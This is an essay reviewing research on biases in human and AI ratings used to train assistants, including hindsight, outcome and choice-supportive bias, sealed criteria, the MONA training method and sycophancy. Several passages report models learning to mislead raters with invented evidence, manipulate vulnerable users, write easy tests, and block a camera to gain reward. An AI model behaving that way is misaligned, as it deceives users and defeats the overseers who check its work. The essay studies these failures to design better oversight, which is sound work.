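Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave people stories to read and told only some of them how the stories had ended. *Hindsight bias* describes one of these stories, about fighting between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Five groups of students read the same background and estimated the probability of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups had each been told that a different ending was the real one, and the fifth had been told nothing about the ending. People who had heard an ending thought it more probable than people who had not, whether or not it was true or likely. Hearing an ending also changed which facts in the story they thought mattered.

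In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to estimate what they would have thought without knowing it, or what people who didn't know it had thought. They overestimated how well they or others would have predicted the outcome, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. If that is right, raters who have seen the result can't easily ignore it when a developer asks them to.

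Hindsight bias is probably weaker than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations if the compared groups are the same size. They thought the cause was more likely how people process information than what they want to believe. If so, even raters with no stake in the result would need protection from the bias.

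Replications of the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the result with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025) also did not support the original result. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues also replicated a related experiment from 1977, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. My guess is that the bias is real but modest and depends a lot on the material, so it can't be counted on to be large for any particular rating task.

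Some evidence also suggests that people can set a known outcome aside when asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew what had happened gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85%. When they then had to answer from a foresight point of view, the average fell to 49.22%, about the level that foresight instructions produced overall. This is more encouraging than Fischhoff's result, but it concerns only probability estimates. A rater can correct an estimate of what was likely and still think worse of whoever made the decision.

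There is stronger evidence for that second effect, outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated it by telling participants the probabilities, so that the result gave them no new information about the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision and others like it on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

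Baron and Hershey asked eight of these students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Four said they had not taken the outcome into account, but all four had rated the successes higher.

In another experiment, 111 students imagined letting a classmate bet on their behalf. The classmate draws a card twice, once from an ordinary deck and once from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, and red wins. If the first draw comes from the mystery deck, it makes sense to stay with that deck after a win, since it now looks better, and to switch after a loss. The classmate always switches, which is the better decision only after a loss. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

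Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case in a preregistered study with 692 people. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory, as some of the original students said they had. Ratings of the decision to operate averaged 1.78 when the patient lived and 0.68 when he died. The difference was 0.77 or 1.10 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the physician had decided, much larger than the usual estimates for hindsight bias. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and their ratings still differed by 0.75 points between the two outcomes.

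Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario, so the effect may be smaller for other decisions. They also point out that neither their study nor Baron and Hershey's included a group that never learned the outcome. We therefore know that ratings are higher after success than after failure, but not whether success raises them, failure lowers them, or both. When a developer starts hiding results from raters, average scores will probably change even if the assistant hasn't.

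Hiding the outcome can also deprive raters of useful evidence. Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. If the assistant skipped a survey report and the record doesn't show it, a burst pipe may be the only sign that something was wrong. The burst pipe would add nothing to a complete record, so the quality of outcome-free ratings depends on the record raters see.

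### How AI models learn from luck

AI models can make the same mistake about their own work. Some AI agents write a short lesson after each task and read it before the next, so a lesson drawn from bad luck can affect later decisions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, October 2026) measures this in 256 synthetic worlds. In each world, an agent can use either of two tools for a routine job, such as sending invoices. The tools cost the same, but a log shows that the better one has succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recent runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

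In each world, a scripted earlier run used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the run a success or a failure. A model read about that run and wrote a lesson from it, following instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. Then a fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next.

When the better tool had failed by chance, fresh sessions given the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, averaged over 11 models. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, they did so 0.4% of the time. Both sets of sessions had the same log and knew about the same failure, so the lesson caused the difference. Lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, sessions with the lesson chose it again only 0.4% of the time.

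Nakayashiki then added a three-sentence note to the instructions for writing lessons, instructing the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. This cut the harm by a little over a third, from a rate of 11.6% to 7.5%. Another version, which used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%.

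Results varied widely between the models in these averages. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after a chance failure, and 33.1% with the note. Mistral Large 4 went from 16.9% to 18.4%, so the note didn't help it. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, even without the note. Some of the switching may have been reasonable, because in half of the worlds the log didn't state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have meant that the tool was currently broken. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in those worlds and 4 in the others, where switching was clearly an error.

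The lesson writer knew the result in every condition, so the experiment tests whether a model will disregard luck when developers tell it to. Several models did so only partly. Withholding the result from the writer would keep luck from influencing the lesson, but the lesson then couldn't warn anyone about a tool that really had broken.

Hiding the outcome is easier with AI judges, since a developer can leave it out of the prompt. This may be well worth doing. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which language models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people did.

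### What sealed criteria did for science

Scientists have a lot of experience with writing down in advance what will count as success. In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the results are. Both help because a researcher who has seen the data can usually find some measure on which the treatment worked, and sincerely believe that it was the important one.

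Studies report positive results much less often when researchers have had to commit to their plans in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

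Sealing may not explain the whole difference, because the papers also differ in other ways. The later heart trials tested new treatments against a standard of care that had improved, which makes a benefit harder to show. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and researchers often choose to replicate findings that they doubt. Leaving out the replications narrows the gap only a little, since the remaining 30 registered reports supported their first hypothesis half the time. But researchers may also pick the registered format for their riskier ideas. A journal that promises to publish null results also removes publication bias, which is a separate problem from researchers changing their criteria. The comparison shows how much more favorable published results can look when nobody has to commit in advance, but not how much of that difference comes from changing the criteria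 after seeing the results.

A sealed record can be changed later as long as the changes are visible. Nakayashiki posted a public, timestamped copy of the study's plan, code and materials before running the main experiment. The paper can therefore list where the study departed from the plan, including a results table produced before a check that should have come first. Similarly, a tenant who adds "no bins under the bedroom window" to a sealed list in week two has done nothing wrong. The developer can score flat A on both the original list and the longer one to see whether the addition changes the verdict.

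### Criteria that people find by looking

People often add criteria as they grade, because they often don't know what they want until they see something they don't want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs they happened to see.

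A list of criteria written before anyone has seen an output will leave things out, and an AI system trained on that list won't be rewarded for providing them. This is a serious objection to fixing criteria in advance. If a tenant looking for a flat forgets to mention damp, the assistant that scores best may well be one that finds cheap, quiet, well-connected flats with mould on the walls. But if people revise their criteria while looking at a result, they may change them to fit it.

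*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, June 2026) proposes a compromise. In the prototype, an expert reads answers from several AI systems, in random order and with the systems' names hidden, and marks the information that a good answer must contain. For example, an expert reading about the avocado trade might highlight a sentence on criminal groups in Mexico and add a short note. A language model then turns the note into a criterion, phrased as a standard question, and checks every system's answer against it. The expert can see which answers a criterion would match before settling on its wording. The model may tidy up a criterion but may not propose one.

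This gives up the strict version of sealing, since the expert has already seen outputs. It still preserves the order in which the human and the AI contribute, and hiding the system names stops the expert from favouring a product they already like. Dietz describes the tool but doesn't report a test of whether it produces better criteria. To allow both discovery and a seal, a developer could let raters develop their criteria on one batch of outputs, finalize the list, and then apply it to a fresh batch. Similarly, the tenant could look round five flats to learn what matters to them, then write the list before the assistant suggests a sixth.

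### Plans that look better than they are

Better criteria don't help a rater who can't tell whether a plan meets them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with people who had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. A correct answer existed but the raters couldn't see it, so they were in the position of someone judging a plan with its result hidden.

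After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with selective or invented evidence. Nobody had instructed it to do this, but persuasive answers received higher scores.

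These were small models from 2024 in one training set-up, so the figures don't carry over to current systems. But the same mechanism has since appeared in the shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings. A rater who never sees the result never finds out about the deception, so errors caused by persuasion can cancel the benefit of avoiding rationalization. These errors are probably worse when the AI system is better at arguing.

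Raters also miss things when nobody is misleading them. Some failures, like the burst pipe, are unforeseeable. The AI could foresee others that the rater could not, and a developer would want to catch those.

### Training on approval given in advance

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", makes early judgment the basis of training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (January 2025) introduced it in *MONA*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to choose the action that leads to the most reward from now on, so at step t it maximizes the expected value of

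rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_H

where rₜ is the reward at step t and H is the last step. If an early action makes a high reward possible later, training reinforces the early action too. Under MONA, the system maximizes only

rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ)

where A is an overseer's approval of action aₜ in situation sₜ. The overseer thinks ahead and approves of actions that seem likely to turn out well. The system itself gets no credit for what happens after the step, so it trains on value that somebody foresaw instead of value that came about.

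The tenant's lease shows why this could matter. Suppose an overseer gives 6 points to a lease with a break clause and 5 to one without. Three months later, tenants who can leave rate the assistant 7, while tenants who are stuck rate it 9 because they have talked themselves into liking the flat. Ordinary training adds these ratings to the overseer's scores, giving 13 for the lease with the clause and 14 for the one without, so the assistant learns to offer the lease that traps tenants. With MONA, the later ratings don't count towards the choice of lease, so the assistant compares only 6 with 5 and offers the break clause. This works even if the overseer knows nothing about rationalization, as long as they wouldn't have approved of trapping tenants for its own sake.

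Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and it was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. In the second, a model prepared loan applications for a later decision, and ordinary training taught it to pass on biased information in a form that an overseer might not notice. In the third, an agent pushed boxes around a simple grid world in view of a camera, and ordinary training taught it to block the camera so that it could collect more reward than its designers intended. MONA prevented these multi-step tricks even though the overseer couldn't detect them.

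MONA's drawback is that it also rules out good plans that the overseer can't recognize. If the best route to a goal begins with a step that looks pointless, ordinary training can discover that route by trial and error, but a MONA agent takes the step only if the overseer approves. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will often perform worse for this reason. How much worse depends on how far ahead the overseer can see, and the settings they tested were small enough for an overseer to judge each step fairly well.

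MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit inside a single step. If the assistant sends the tenant a message full of reasons to love the station and the survey follows immediately, the message and its reward belong to the same step, so training will still reinforce sending such messages. It will also still reinforce writing plans to charm the overseer. MONA removes the incentive to arrange the tenant's circumstances so that they later approve, but not the incentive that Wen and colleagues studied.

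### Judging alone before seeing the AI's view

One response to persuasion is to give raters help from another AI, such as an AI judge that points out flaws. The order then matters, because people lean heavily on any suggestion they see first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled themes in recorded community conversations. When people worked unaided, their majority decisions included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. Grading GPT-4 against the labels it had influenced made it seem far more accurate, raising its average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.47 to 0.79.

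In a two-round design, the developer saves the rater's unaided judgment before showing them the AI's view. The rater may then revise it. The developer keeps both ratings, so the first is still available if the AI turns out to be wrong.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this design in July 2026 with twelve experts and twelve teaching videos. The experts first scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They then saw the scores and reasons given by EduPanel, an AI judge, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had read EduPanel's comments, which favours any expert who moved towards them. Measured against references based only on the experts' unaided scores, the error fell by 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of that improvement may come from a second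 look, since no group rated the videos twice without AI help.

EduPanel did catch things that people missed. For example, one video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase, and all twelve experts overlooked the error. The experts also agreed with one another more in the second round, which Dong and colleagues treat as separate evidence that EduPanel helps. I find that less convincing because, as Schroeder and colleagues warn, people who have all read the same AI's opinion will tend to agree more whether it is right or wrong.

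To test whether the experts were simply deferring to EduPanel, Dong and colleagues replaced some of its scores with wrong ones, leaving 26 usable errors. The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 out of 5 for these errors and 3.85 for scores that were about right. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the good scores. But they seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a good score.

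The experts may have revised so few scores because they had considered the videos carefully and saw no reason to change their minds. They may also have avoided the effort of revising. In an experiment with 2,784 people, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that participants accepted more of an AI's mistakes when flagging one meant having to supply the correction. Or the experts may have been defending the scores they had already written down. Recording a judgment is a choice, so choice-supportive bias can affect it. EduPanel's data can't separate these explanations, because the same experts gave both ratings. A first step would be to show the AI's view and the first-round score to someone who hadn't given that score.

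## Do raters who had no part in the choice judge better?

People who had no part in a choice have less reason to defend it, and experiments with managers suggest that they often judge it more strictly. But they also know less about it, and just learning what somebody else chose can bias them too. A developer who asks a stranger to rate the tenant's flat has to decide whether less rationalization makes up for less knowledge.

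### Three ties to a choice

A rater may have made the choice, may have to live with it, or may have to answer for it. Often all three are true of the same rater, but sometimes only one is. Suppose the tenant's sister picks flat A from the assistant's shortlist and the tenant lives in it. The tenant's company pays for the move, and its relocation manager has to explain the expense if the move goes wrong.

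The sister won't have to live with the train noise, but she chose flat A, so choice-supportive bias affects her most. The tenant didn't choose it but lives there, and people can start rationalizing a situation just because it has become theirs. The manager may privately think the flat is a mistake and still report that it's fine, because a low score would lead to awkward questions. A confidential survey could therefore get a more honest answer from the manager without changing the other two's answers, because they already believe what they say.

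Something like the manager's problem also occurs in staff appraisals. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) cites a 1990 study by Klimoski and Inks in which raters tended to give employees higher ratings when they had to answer to those employees. However, *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on raters who expect a supervisor to review their work, cites evidence that people think harder and may show less bias when they have to justify their views. The effect probably depends on who will be asking, because raters have a reason to be kind if they must face the employee, but a reason to be careful if they must face a neutral reviewer.

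Each tie also gives a person knowledge, or a reason to seek it, that an uncommitted rater starts without. The sister remembers why she turned down flat B, the tenant knows how loud the five o'clock train is through the bedroom wall, and the manager has a good reason to read the lease.

Whether the loss matters depends on how much strangers still notice. In the earlier example, rationalization shrank a 5-point gap between the flats to 1 point, and the developer needed about 141 tenants per flat to detect it. Suppose strangers notice 2 of the 5 points, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 3. The developer then needs about 63 strangers per flat. So strangers can be less informed and less consistent than tenants and still be better at telling the flats apart. But if they notice only 1 point, the developer needs about 251 strangers per flat and would do better to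 ask the tenants.

### Managers who rate their own hires

The closest evidence on removing the first tie comes from personnel ratings. *Performance Evaluation in a Dynamic Context* (Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman, 1982) reports an experiment with 298 business majors, whose design Angelovski and colleagues describe. Students played a vice president of a large retail company. One group chose which of three employees to promote to store manager, and the other learned that a predecessor had already decided. Both then saw figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly. Students who had made the choice recommended larger pay rises, saw more potential in the manager and forecast higher sales and profits than those who had not.

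The forecasts matter for AI feedback because they predict facts, not rewards. A tenant who helped choose a flat may give both an inflated forecast and an inflated review of life there, which would weaken the method of comparing the two.

Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice experiments applies here too. Students in the first group rated the candidate they had liked best, while those in the second group rated a predecessor's pick and many might have preferred someone else. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from preferences that existed before the choice.

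In a 1988 follow-up, which Angelovski and colleagues also describe, Schoorman studied real supervisors in a large public-sector organization. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring the employee they were rating, and had agreed with the decision, gave higher ratings than supervisors who had taken no part. Those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings than the uninvolved supervisors, though this effect was weaker. So taking part in a decision can also make a rater too harsh, if the decision went against them. The study had no outside measure of how good the employees were, and supervisors who backed a candidate may sometimes have been right.

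Later studies support this finding. In *Bias in performance ratings*, 210 people chose one of two candidates for a sales job and later rated the person they had picked, the person they had rejected or someone they had not seen before. They rated their own pick too favourably. In *The impact of hiring directors' choice‐supportive bias and escalation of commitment*, Zorn, DeGhetto and colleagues (2020) report a similar bias among 73 company directors towards chief executives they had helped to hire.

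*Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation* tracked managers' eyes as they read an employee's results, to test whether these raters look harder for good news. Managers gave higher ratings to employees they had recommended, but they did not spend a larger share of their attention on the favourable results. If that holds elsewhere, making sure the tenant reads the whole noise report won't remove the bias, because the tenant can read all of it and still weigh it differently.

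### Colleagues who only knew who had been hired

Angelovski and colleagues' experiment compared people who had made a choice with people who only knew about it. Students playing managers read six candidates' answers to a short personality questionnaire and recommended one to hire. Each manager then had three employees: the recommended candidate, one the manager had passed over, and one who had been there from the start. All three employees read a business case and answered two open questions about it. The manager graded the answers from 0 to 100, and the employees graded one another's. Three outside graders, who could not know who had written each answer, also graded the answers.

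The table shows the average grade of the recommended employee minus that of the employee the manager had passed over. The colleagues in the last column are the employees who had been there from the start, so nobody had hired or rejected them during the experiment.

| Version of the experiment | Outside graders | Managers | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager gets fixed pay | −0.2 | 9.7 | 14.0 |
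| Manager's pay depends on employees' performance | 2.1 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Manager does the task before grading | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.7 |

The outside graders saw little difference between the two employees. The managers favoured their own pick. The colleagues favoured the manager's pick even more, though they had no say in the hiring and their grades affected nobody's pay. After adjustment for how generously each person graded, the colleagues' bias was statistically significant in all three versions. The managers' bias was clear only in the first version, where they overrated the person they had recommended (p = 0.017, one-tailed). In the other two, they seemed to mark down the person they had passed over, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.064 and 0.075, one-tailed). Each version had only 30 managers.

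Angelovski et al. attribute the colleagues' grades to conformity. The colleagues had not seen the questionnaire, so they may also have reasonably assumed that the manager knew something they didn't. In fact, the main personality traits it measured did not predict how well people did the task. Whatever the cause, the colleagues were biased even though they had no responsibility for the choice, because they still knew what it was. A stranger who reads that the tenant took flat A before rating it is in the same position.

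Expertise and incentives did not help much either. In the version where managers did the task first, those who did it better showed more bias. In a fourth version, managers earned more the closer their grades came to the outside graders', but Angelovski and colleagues report that they were still biased.

### Changing the decision-maker

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of the resources already spent on it. A company might invest in a weak division again because closing it would mean admitting the first investment was a mistake. A common remedy is to let someone else make the next decision, since that person has no past decision to justify.

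Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, show how using people who had no part in the choice can fail. In their first experiment, 55 students read that a financial vice president, "BG", had invested $5 million in one of two divisions, which then did worse than the other. The students took over from BG and divided $10 million between the two. Those who had imagined BG's thoughts and feelings as he made his decision put more into the division he had chosen than those who had tried to stay objective, by 0.58 standard deviations.

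In the second experiment, 54 students wrote about a day in another student's life, and some were told to see the world through his eyes. They then learned that he had hired someone who did badly, and they took over the employee's annual review. The students who had taken his perspective gave the employee more pay and holiday than the others did (0.59 standard deviations). The third experiment used 33 economics majors, who had presumably learned to ignore money already spent. Those who had just written about working with other people invested more in a predecessor's failing division than those who had written about working alone (0.96 standard deviations). The first group also felt worse about themselves after seeing the result, as if the mistake had been partly theirs.

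These experiments were small, and their effects may well be overestimates. They also didn't include people who had made the first decision themselves, so they can't show whether a sympathetic successor is as biased as the original decision-maker. But they suggest a risk in telling raters to imagine being the user, as a developer might do if worried that strangers don't understand users. The raters could take on the user's urge to defend the choice along with some understanding of it.

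If a developer can't replace the rater, making failure less embarrassing may help. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of getting people to respond to evidence that their decision had gone wrong, and making bad outcomes less threatening was among the most effective. The tenant's survey might include a note saying that many people change their minds about a flat and that a low score won't affect the lease.

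### Strangers who read other people's conversations

Most raters of AI systems judge text, not flats. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared people who had talked to a chatbot with outsiders who only read the conversation. It used 1,920 existing conversations with four chatbots that now look very old. Each person had acted out an assigned emotional situation, then rated the chatbot on qualities such as empathy and politeness. In October 2023, Svikhnushina and Pu paid three outsiders for each task to read the same conversations and answer the same questions.

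The outsiders barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Their ratings of individual conversations also correlated only weakly with the users' ratings, at 0.32. GPT-4, given the same conversations and detailed instructions, reached a correlation of 0.58.

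Much of the poor match with users may follow from the poor match among outsiders. If we treat 0.11 as the reliability of one outsider's rating, the reliability of an average over k outsiders is roughly

0.11k / (1 + 0.11(k − 1))

The average of three outsiders' ratings has a reliability of 0.27. Ratings that noisy could not be expected to correlate with the users' ratings at more than about √0.27, or 0.52, even if the outsiders were judging exactly the same thing. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a developer would need about 33 outsiders per conversation. GPT-4's better result suggests that the conversations held useful information that human readers missed, so the outsiders' trouble wasn't only a lack of context.

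Averaging over whole chatbots gave a much closer match between outsiders' and users' ratings, with a correlation of 0.97. But this figure comes from very few data points, and the correlation between the rankings was only 0.61, which could be due to chance. This pattern is typical when one system differs a lot from the rest. Outsiders could reliably tell one chatbot from the others, while users found finer differences. Outsiders' ratings may be good enough to identify a terrible assistant but too noisy to choose between two decent ones.

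Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that developers should prioritize feedback from users. That follows if the user's opinion is the right standard, which is a reasonable assumption when the question is whether a chatbot felt empathetic. However, these users were acting out a situation. They had not taken the chatbot's advice or lived with the results, so they had little to rationalize. Although the study shows what outsiders miss, it therefore can't show how much their judgment would benefit from having no decision to defend.

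### Users who like being told they are right

Users' ratings look less trustworthy when the AI has taken their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them too much. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, other forum users who had no part in the conflict had decided that the writer was at fault. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average.

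Two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people tested how this affects users. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written such a post and read an AI response that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a supportive or critical AI. On a 1-to-7 scale, people who got support rated their own behaviour as more right, by about 2 points in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologize or put things right, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Yet they rated the supportive responses about 9% higher in quality, and some called the supportive AI "objective" or "fair".

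Reassuring messages from the assistant could affect the tenant in the same way. Participants in the first experiment had no real conflict to defend, but the AI's message influenced them more than it influenced people in the second experiment, who were discussing their own lives. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different situations and lengths of conversation, but having no tie to a choice clearly didn't prevent people from being persuaded.

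Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism, so either could have caused the difference. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a neutral comparison. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a supportive AI, compared with one with a neutral AI, did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that criticism may account for part of the effect they found.

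Users preferred the supportive AI even when they had a neutral one to compare it with. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people talked to a supportive, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the supportive one, often because they felt it understood them best. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a three-week study, users kept rating the supportive AI as more helpful than the neutral one, so repeated use did not correct the ratings.

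Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how far approval can depart from accuracy. They used instructions to make one version of GPT-5.4-mini "objective" and two sycophantic, and left a fourth, ordinary version without special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day week, with one of the four versions, the objective version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version.

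Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions that had no correct answer, and the objective assistant may also have sounded colder, so their results don't show that users reward inaccuracy. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the four versions. An AI grader that didn't know which version had helped found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. An outside rater who checked only these emails would have had no reason to prefer the objective version. Checking only the facts would not have shown the rater how it treated people.

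### Why disagreement does not show who is wrong

Suppose the tenant gives flat A an 8 and a stranger gives it a 4. As before, let v be the rating the tenant would give without rationalizing. Write the tenant's rating as v + a, where a is the effect of rationalization, and the stranger's as v + m, where m is the stranger's error from missing context or different values. Subtracting one from the other gives

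(v + a) − (v + m) = a − m

The true value v cancels out, so a gap of 4 points could mean that the flat is worth 4 and the tenant is rationalizing, that it is worth 8 and the stranger overlooked something good about it, or that it is worth 6 and both misjudged it by 2 points. More tenants and strangers would give a more precise estimate of the gap, but they would not show how much of it comes from each group's error.

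Agreement among the strangers doesn't show that they are right either, since they may all lack the same information. The Reddit users had read only one side of each conflict, and Cheng and colleagues point out that the users' verdicts probably reflect American norms. A hundred strangers who hate long commutes will agree that flat A is better, even if this tenant would happily spend twenty more minutes on a train to get a quiet bedroom. They have the facts about the flat right but judge it by their own values instead of the tenant's, and averaging their judgments doesn't correct for that.

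A developer can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Bazerman and colleagues gave people the same evidence and varied whether they had made the choice, so comparing the groups helps show how having made it affects judgment. A developer can also keep the facts the same and change who describes them. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The ordinary version of the model sided with the writer both times in 24.64% of the pairs, and the most sycophantic version did so in 62.73%. A judge that sides with both writers is being swayed by who is speaking, and a developer can detect that without knowing who was right. Similarly, a developer could show some strangers a description of flat A written by its tenant and others a description written by someone who turned it down.

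### Whom the AI learns to please

Outside raters had no part in the choice, but they still have to answer to an employer for their ratings. Svikhnushina and Pu's study required workers to have at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%, so someone who depends on this work has good reason to avoid annoying a client. Svikhnushina and Pu rejected a quarter of the assignments because of concerns about speed or contradictory answers, not because they disliked the opinions, but raters don't always know what will get their work rejected. If an AI company pays for ratings of its own assistant, raters may guess that it wants favorable ratings, or that it wants them to follow its guidelines even where the user would object.

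An AI system learns to please whoever gives its reward, so if outside raters give it, the system learns to please them instead of users. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had learned to convince this sort of rater. A developer might therefore let users give the reward and let an outside judge veto bad examples.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognize them and behaved well towards the others. The researchers then had an AI judge, rather than the users, identify problematic conversations, which they removed from the training data. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing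 subtler manipulation.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and that users give the manipulative ones a 9 and the honest ones a 7. If the judge catches 90 of the manipulative ones and those are removed, the 10 it missed are the highest-rated conversations left in the training data. Training then rewards whatever those 10 have in common, including the features that got them past the judge. A better judge would miss fewer, but users would still rate the ones it missed above the honest ones.

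Later studies show that the underlying problem persists, but they haven't settled whether a stronger judge would fix it. Sharma and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's reward models did not reliably discourage disempowering replies. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated views between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time (50% would be neutral).

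### Rotating raters and using the tenant's criteria

Rotating raters makes it harder for an AI system to learn one person's tastes, and gives raters less time to become attached to a product or a team. It also limits the effect of any one rater's quirks, which matters when individual outsiders' ratings are as noisy as those in Svikhnushina and Pu's study. But rotation doesn't remove preferences that all the raters share, or their common interest in pleasing whoever pays them. Gunia and colleagues' results also suggest that a new rater from the same team may feel responsible for a colleague's earlier judgment. It would be safer to recruit raters through several organizations, and to have someone other than the developer decide whether a rater gets more work.

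The tenant's sealed criteria can replace some of the missing context and keep the stranger's own values from deciding the result. The stranger would get the dated list of criteria, the journey time and a noise reading from the bedroom at 5 a.m., then score the flat on each criterion before giving an overall rating. They could answer "can't tell" and send the tenant a factual question, such as whether the windows were open during the reading. The tenant would reply with the fact but no opinion of the flat. The developer would not ask the stranger to imagine being the tenant. The list would also set the weights, so a stranger who hates commuting would still have to count quiet twice as much as the journey.

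The list may still leave out something like damp, so the form needs a space for other problems. The studies above didn't test rotation and sealed criteria together, so we can only guess how well they work together.

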